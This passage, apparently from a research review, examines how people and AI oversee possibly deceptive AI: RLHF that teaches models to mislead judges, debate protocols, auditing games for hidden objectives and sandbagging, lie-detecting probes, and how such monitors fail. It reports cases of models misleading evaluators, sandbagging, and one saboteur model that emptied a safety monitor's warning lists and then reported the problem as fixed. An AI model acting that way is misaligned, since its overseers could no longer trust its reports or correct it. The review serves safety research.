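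Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. That is mildly reassuring, but someone can trust AI in general and still reject good advice. In the DISARM experiment, general trust fell whether or not people had used the interface, though the researchers measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation. But DISARM's users lost more faith than the others that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a worse outcome, in which warnings about AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general without reducing the influence of specific falsehoods.

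The savings-plan experiment gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose a warning halves the influence of any adviser it appears on, so that results move halfway back towards the 64% of correct choices people made without advice. It would then raise correct choices by 15 points when the adviser is dishonest (from 34% to 49%) and lower them by 11.5 points when the adviser is honest (from 87% to 75.5%). If p is the share of dishonest advisers, a warning on every adviser does more good than harm only when

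15p > 11.5(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 43%. If a detector could pick out dishonest advisers as accurately as AI Watchdog's classifier picked out manipulative replies, the threshold would fall to about 17%. These figures depend on the assumption that warnings weaken good and bad advice equally, which is what an experiment with an honest adviser would need to test.

Wrong warnings can also be deliberate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor is itself a kind of persuader if it changes people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation. A retailer that ran one could set it to warn people about a rival's honest assistant but not about its own. They therefore recommend independent audits of the monitor. They also recommend software that runs on the user's own device, because a company that watched everyone's conversations could learn which people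 are easiest to influence.

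## Human judges of answers they cannot check

Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training can produce a model that misleads them, even if nobody gave it a hidden objective.

### How approval can reward being convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. First, people grade or compare a sample of answers. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgments, because paying someone to read every answer would cost too much. Finally, the language model writes a very large number of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

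The score measures approval, not correctness. If a model is right a share c of the time, and judges approve a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then

approval = ch + f(1 − c)

If a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 60% of its answers overall. To raise that to 70% through better answers alone, the model would have to be right 75% of the time. Approval would also reach 70% if the model's accuracy stayed the same but its wrong answers became convincing enough for judges to approve 60% of them. Both changes raise approval by the same amount, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn. On questions that are hard for the model, it may be easier to learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

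### Judges with three minutes, or ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive. They trained two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. People then judged the answers each model gave before and after the training.

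For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
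|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted ratings of chatbots in general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in false approvals, which are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. Judges approved more answers overall after the training, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that readers caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their verdicts became less accurate than chance.

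The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for being correct. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that it was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so judges had to rely on tests instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was laid out clearly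 enough for people to find the mistake.

The programming result partly follows from the study's design. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. It agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with one another, but a model trained on it could be expected to learn to pass simple tests. The reading results are more worrying because both of those rewards came from human ratings, one of them from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. The models were small, though, and judges with more time might have caught more errors.

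Newer and more capable models can also learn to fool a judge, at least when the judge is an AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each solution was correct. The judge's scores kept rising, but after a while the share of correct solutions fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The experiment doesn't show how human judges would have done.

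### Misleading without meaning to

It's hard to find a deceptive purpose in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers wanted to reward good answers, and no prompt told the models to mislead anyone. Training reinforced whatever raised the score, much as evolution preserved the opossum's habit of playing dead. A model can learn that answers with statistics score well without representing whether the statistics are true or what a reader will believe. The models could also have learned something closer to a goal, such as winning approval by any means, and we can't tell which from the judges' verdicts.

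Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had an almost perfect AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a certain trigger. It did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training. Those models may have had no internal sign of lying, or the detector may have learned only the signs of deliberate sabotage. An overseer who looks only for bad intentions could therefore approve a model that has none but still misleads people with two out of three of its wrong answers.

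### Why an opponent might help

The judges in that experiment had to find the flaws themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on a debate game. Two AIs give answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. One AI wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to show the judge the flaws in what the other says.

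"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but neither AI can hide a fact that the other would gain by mentioning.

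An opponent can also help a judge settle a question that is too big to check directly. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with that half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it's prime. For a range of a billion numbers, it takes about 30 rounds.

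Irving and colleagues describe this advantage using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify a single adviser's answer to a problem if the answer comes with a short proof. Such problems form the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't algorithms.

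In practice, honesty wins a debate only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. The judge has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out, and any evidence the debaters reveal has to be genuine, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Training also has to reach the point where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Finally, the two AIs must really be opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of debates between AIs before an AI judge, lists this as an assumption of its simple form of debate.

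### Hidden stories and verified quotations

The first experiments with human judges, in 2022, found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer exchanges and skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team.

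The questions were about science fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. One defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each could support an argument with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate. In a comparison group, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

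In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story and quotation, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters. They also measured how well people did with only the question and the two answers.

| Experiment and debaters | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | not tested | 74% | 84% |
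| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate judges, like players in the detective game, have to pick the honest one of two AIs. By the same formula, the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges converts to a d′ of about 1.7, compared with the players' 0.24. The judges had verified quotations, which the opposing AI could dispute, while the players had no records to check and their two chatbots couldn't answer each other. But they also had weeks of practice, and the researchers had kept only 21 of the original 30 judges, so we can't attribute the whole difference to debate.

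Most of the single adviser's disadvantage compared with debate comes from what a dishonest adviser leaves out. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the judges' mistakes with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In human debates, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence in 46% of the judges' mistakes, and the judge had stopped after a single round in 25%. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in this study. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued alone for the right one, which helps explain why debate didn't improve on a single GPT-4 adviser.

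Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. They also note that their models had been trained to be honest, so a model with a real tendency to deceive might argue the dishonest side better.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges who already had opinions about the subject, which nobody has about an obscure science fiction story they haven't read. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about it with help from GPT-4o, which could cite reference documents.

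Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, who was again wrong about half the time. When that adviser argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started out right, the person switched to the wrong answer about half the time. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, a difference from zero that could be due to chance.

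*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the debaters had no source text to quote. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn.

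Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, too few for either the gap between 57.6% and chance or the gap between the two groups' final scores to be statistically reliable. An accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27, close to the detective game's result.

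Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case added nothing. Individual judges who were very sure of their verdict after a debate were right 75% of the time, so an overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though this would have left nearly three quarters of the cases unsettled.

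Weaker AI models didn't benefit in the same way when they were the judges, and some got worse. But they were far more accurate than the human judges to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right claim 85% of the time before seeing any debate, so a person who just asked it would have beaten the human judges. Asking the model isn't a solution, because a person who simply accepts its answer isn't overseeing it. Still, a fair test of debate has to compare it with more than an adviser who is wrong half the time.

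Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them talk to an AI that answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Some of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They deferred to the AI less as a result and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the others) wasn't reliably higher. This null result comes from a simple version of debate, with only two written arguments and an old AI.

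In studies so far, debate has helped human judges most when the debaters could point to evidence the judge could trust. Without such evidence, the gains have been small and uncertain. No experiment has yet shown people using debate to supervise an AI on work beyond their own abilities.

### Whether judges reward skill or truth

A skilled debater might win with the wrong answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: returning to a point it had planted early on, including a logical fallacy, using impressive jargon or writing at greater length. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a bonus if they named the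 culprit.

The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. No single trick had a reliable effect. Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used one. Of those judges, 48% had favoured that side, compared with 63% of the others, although they may have been more careful readers.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but speaking order may not have caused the difference. Each of the four stories had the same speaking order in every version, so this compares one pair of stories with another, and one pair may just have been easier.

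Khan and colleagues offer the main reply to this objection. When they selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the debaters improved faster at defending right answers than wrong ones, and the judge's accuracy rose. With a single adviser, more persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Persuasive skill therefore seemed to favour the truth as long as both sides had it. But the judges in that part of the study were AI models, the quotations were verified, and selecting the best of 16 drafts is a much weaker pressure towards persuasiveness than training. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones, and they suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. Their persuaders had no opponent, so the two findings don't conflict.

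Results from actual training support both sides of the argument. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic trained to convince the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. But in early runs, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored them. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limits how well the critic can explain a real mistake.

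Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists, as some have proposed for courtrooms. In their study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, but nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

### Arguments too long to check

Even a judge who is immune to rhetoric can face an argument whose flaw nobody can find. A dishonest debater might present a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step, and a judge who checked ten steps at random would have only a 10% chance of finding it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that in earlier forms of debate, where a debater who can't identify a flaw loses, this tactic lets the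 dishonest side force a draw.

One problem is that the original theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can always succeed with work that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater does exponentially more. For a problem of size 50, the honest debater might need 50² (2,500) steps while the dishonest one takes 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion). One debater commits to a claim about each step, the other can challenge any of them, and the judge checks only the challenged step. This works if the problem has a solution that can be broken into such steps and if small errors in individual steps don't change the final answer too much.

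The safety case sketch relies on a further version, called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. If it thinks that each of a hundred independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

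so it can doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. The designers want to set the rewards so that obfuscation becomes a losing strategy. These are results and proposals about idealised debaters, and they leave open whether a person could follow such a debate or make reliable judgements about its smallest claims.

The gap in ability between the AIs and the judge may also matter more than the rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared four oversight games played between AIs. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rate of all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

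### Winning honestly with a hidden purpose

Debate tests whether a claim is true. It bears on a debater's intentions only indirectly, by making some dishonest arguments less likely to win, and an AI with a hidden objective may be able to pursue it without using those arguments.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine this mathematically. A debater can usually win with any of several true arguments, so it can pick the one that also serves another purpose. If Φ stands for success in the debate and Ψ for success at the hidden objective, the debater chooses the strategy that maximises

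Φ + λΨ, provided that Φ is at least γ

where λ is how much the hidden objective matters to it and γ is the lowest chance of winning that would still look acceptable. In their model of a debate, each statement has to be accurate only within a certain tolerance. A debater can shade every statement slightly in one direction without affecting who wins. The shading reveals information about something the judge never asked about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

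In the bookshop, a customer could ask two AIs to debate whether the sponsored novel is slow and thoughtful. If it is, the honest AI could prove it with the three most glowing reviews or with three lukewarm ones that mention the pace. Either set would lead the customer to the right verdict, but the glowing reviews would also encourage them to buy the book.

Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's small deviations lean in the same direction over several rounds. This limits how far a debater can pursue a hidden objective but doesn't rule one out. The check works on numerical estimates, which are much easier to compare than the tone of three book reviews.

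The customer could instead have the AIs debate whether the assistant is secretly promoting something. If the opponent could quote the system prompt, the quote would settle the question, just as a verified line from a story does. Without access to the prompt, the opponent could only make accusations, and the customer would again have to choose between two fluent AIs. If the opponent were a copy of the assistant with the same instructions, it might not try to expose them.

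## Expert teams searching a model for a hidden objective

Specialists who audit a model for its developer can often examine much that the bookshop's customer can't, including the system prompt, the text the model learned from, and the numbers it computes as it writes. They can also question the model thousands of times, while the festival visitors who played the detective game could ask only eight questions.

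In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known problem and other teams try to find out what it is. According to the summary in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the builders trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, so its objective was in effect to write whatever a reward model would wrongly score highly. They then trained it not to reveal that objective.

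*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, and DeepMind's summary concludes that success relied heavily on samples of that data. This is plausible, but one team is a very small comparison group. If one of the four was going to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

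### Repeating the game with AI investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity.

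A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Data search and the internal tools were both key to winning, which supports the explanation for the human team's failure. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high.

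Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour was inventing citations about AI safety, and another was quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

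With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but ten guesses is generous. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find.

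### When some of the models are harmless

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received three harmless models and two that underperformed on some tests.

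The auditors spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. They were right about only one of the five models, although someone tossing a coin would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time. The builders had given the harmless models odd habits that didn't affect their scores, and the auditors mistook many of these for signs of sandbagging.

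The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. If they kept their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, they had now classified all five as sandbagging.

Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But developers don't need that proof if they only want to know what a model can do.

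A later audit went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher, Samuel Bowman, then reviewed the results. Within two hours he had classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% sure that each saboteur was one, and he put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur below 50%.

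The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely affected the averages, which covered thousands of others, many of which showed some minor misbehaviour. Bowman found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores. In one, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed.

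These models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging audit. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their methods would catch a model that sabotaged openly.

### What inspection adds to conversation

Training data can explicitly describe the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues used a method inspired by the Marks game to train half of their models on invented documents that described the hidden behaviour, with 40,000 documents for each behaviour. An auditor who could search these documents would hardly need to talk to the model.

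Comparing conversations can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers and balanced feedback to everyone else, so a researcher talking to it would have seen only the praise. The investigator rarely identified this behaviour by chatting with the model, but did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model repeatedly wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

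Large numbers of conversations also help with rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for ten conversations and over 99% for 500. This assumes that the auditor's test situations resemble the ones that trigger the behaviour.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can suggest what to ask it about. For each word, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have tools that link patterns in them to topics. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 with a tool that showed activity related to AI governance. However, with each of two tools that used only text, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

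Across the benchmark, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confessing. One tool adjusted activations to make the models more honest, but they then confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

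A model's confession may be weak evidence that it has a hidden objective. An online summary of *Did you lie?*, a 2026 paper on lie detectors, reports that the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's activations. They record the activations while the model makes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The main argument for probes is that a capable enough deceiver could write exactly what an honest model would, so its text would not reveal the lie. Probes also work without outside facts about the subject. In the sandbagging audit, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also flagged harmless models.

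*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found some support for this approach. It tested four kinds of detector on 31 models told to lie about trivia, and all four worked better on more capable models. Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

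| What the detector uses | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations while replying to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, an AI that read the model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on lies trained into the model. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so their test favoured any detector that could read that reasoning.

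Other projects have found the same weakness on unfamiliar lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to report whether they had just lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. In a contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five probes tested rated lies as more honest than truths on at least one unfamiliar set of examples.

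Reversed results suggest that a probe detects something that only accompanied honesty in its training examples. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose role-play tests many probes failed, tried to identify it. In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. With Llama 3.3 70B, nearly every earlier probe tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because that answer followed the instruction about brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe whose training included false answers that obeyed instructions. Its AUC stayed at 0.90 or above in the role-play tests on all three models they used, but they expect that there are other misleading cues still to be found.

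The role-play failures are harder to interpret. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's statements as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because a reader gets the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. But a detector looking for an intention to deceive could reasonably not flag statements made in character. That reasoning doesn't explain the failure on the sum in brackets.

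Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be one of several tools that help auditors decide where to look. But they consider it well out of reach for a detector to support a claim like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Even good published results can be fragile. Goldowsky-Dill and others had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, but the share caught fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the threshold.

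### The shortage of known deceivers

To test a detector properly, researchers need examples they know are honest and examples they know are strategically deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough deceptive examples, because labelling an answer as deceptive requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

One experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how hard it is to establish even what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie. But they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas it almost always dropped its more theatrical roles when simply asked to stop role-playing. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, the answer was honest, and a detector that flagged it as a lie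 would be wrong.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples of models that lie. They trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form and explained why in its written reasoning, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The better of their two base models acted on its planted belief in 78% of new situations where it was relevant. They also surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

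Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases whose lies are detectable in some way. A model's written reasoning is the most convenient place to look, but Smith and colleagues warn that a detector validated on deception that models put into words might miss deception they leave unstated. Labels are also unreliable in practice. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labelled examples, about a quarter of the labels changed.

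### People and AI judging together

If experts and detectors both make mistakes, but different ones, combining people with AI might help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested this. People recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The "combined" column shows the results of a rule that used GPT-5-mini's verdict unless its confidence was low, and otherwise used the people's majority vote.

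| What the suspicious AI was doing | People (majority vote) | AI | Combined | Calling every transcript suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring while pushing a hidden request, such as clicking a link | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | about 64% |
| Doing office work with a secret harmful task | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | about 67% |
| Defending wrong answers to quiz questions | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | about 67% |

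The last column is this report's estimate, not the paper's. It is based on the share of deceptive transcripts in the whole collection, about two thirds, and the share in the test portion may differ slightly. By this estimate, both the people and the AI did worse on the office work than someone who called every assistant deceptive without reading anything. Across all three tasks, the people's majority vote was right about 66% of the time, roughly what that person would score.

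The tutoring task may have been easier than it looks, because only the deceptive transcripts contained a strange request. The honest ones were real openings that another AI had continued with harmless chat.

Combining verdicts added nothing because, on these tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance. People and the AI made somewhat different mistakes. People were better at noticing social tricks and everyday signs of fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage buried in routine steps. A rule that correctly identified whom to trust in each case could have used these differences. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting the work into smaller questions for people and AI to share, but the AI wrote questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant was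 acting suspiciously.

The readers were not specialists, and the researchers had removed the assistants' private reasoning and secret instructions, partly because the reasoning made the task too easy. In the Anthropic audit, an expert had much more to read, and the expert and the AI together did beat the AI alone. They also divided the work differently. The agent produced and ranked the evidence, and Bowman read the worst of it and decided. This arrangement looks better than a vote, but the evidence for it comes from one person and five models.

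### From planted objectives to ones that arise by themselves

In all these auditing games, researchers deliberately put the problem into the model, which may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed from rewards would have no documents describing it, and it might not be possible to state in a sentence that an auditor could guess.

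There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about doing so, while a model that came up with the plan itself might write it down. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model would have to be aware of the most dangerous goals in many different situations, which would give auditors more chances to find them.

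The best evidence on whether findings from planted objectives apply to unplanted ones is discouraging. A detector that Wen and colleagues tried caught deliberately planted sabotage but largely failed on models that had become misleading through ordinary training, though those models may have had no intention to detect. In AuditBench, the average success rate varied from 51.3% to 22.2% depending on how researchers planted the same 14 behaviours and trained the models not to confess. If the training method matters that much, we can't infer much about unplanted objectives from planted ones.

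Audits do find some behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found such behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift towards what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But the model wasn't known to be hiding this, and nobody can know how many behaviours the audit missed.

A clean audit is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have found a real problem. If p is the chance of a hidden objective before the audit, h is the chance that the audit would find it, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then the chance that remains after a clean result is

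p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A clean result from an audit that succeeds 75% of the time, as the human teams did in the Marks game, would lower that chance to 2.7%. At the pooled AI agents' 42% success rate, a clean result would lower it to 6.1%. If an audit could find only one in ten of the objectives that arise by themselves, a clean result would lower it to 9.1%.

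## What this means for relying on human overseers

Most overseers have far less to go on than an audit team. Many see only a finished conversation and have to decide whether the AI in it was honest. Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 conversations, and the AI had a hidden objective in 1% of them. If the overseer does as well as the average judge of human lies (a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%), the verdicts look like this:

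| The AI was | Seems dishonest | Seems honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Honest | 3,861 | 6,039 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,908 | 6,092 | 10,000 |

Only 47 of the 3,908 accusations are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single conversation:

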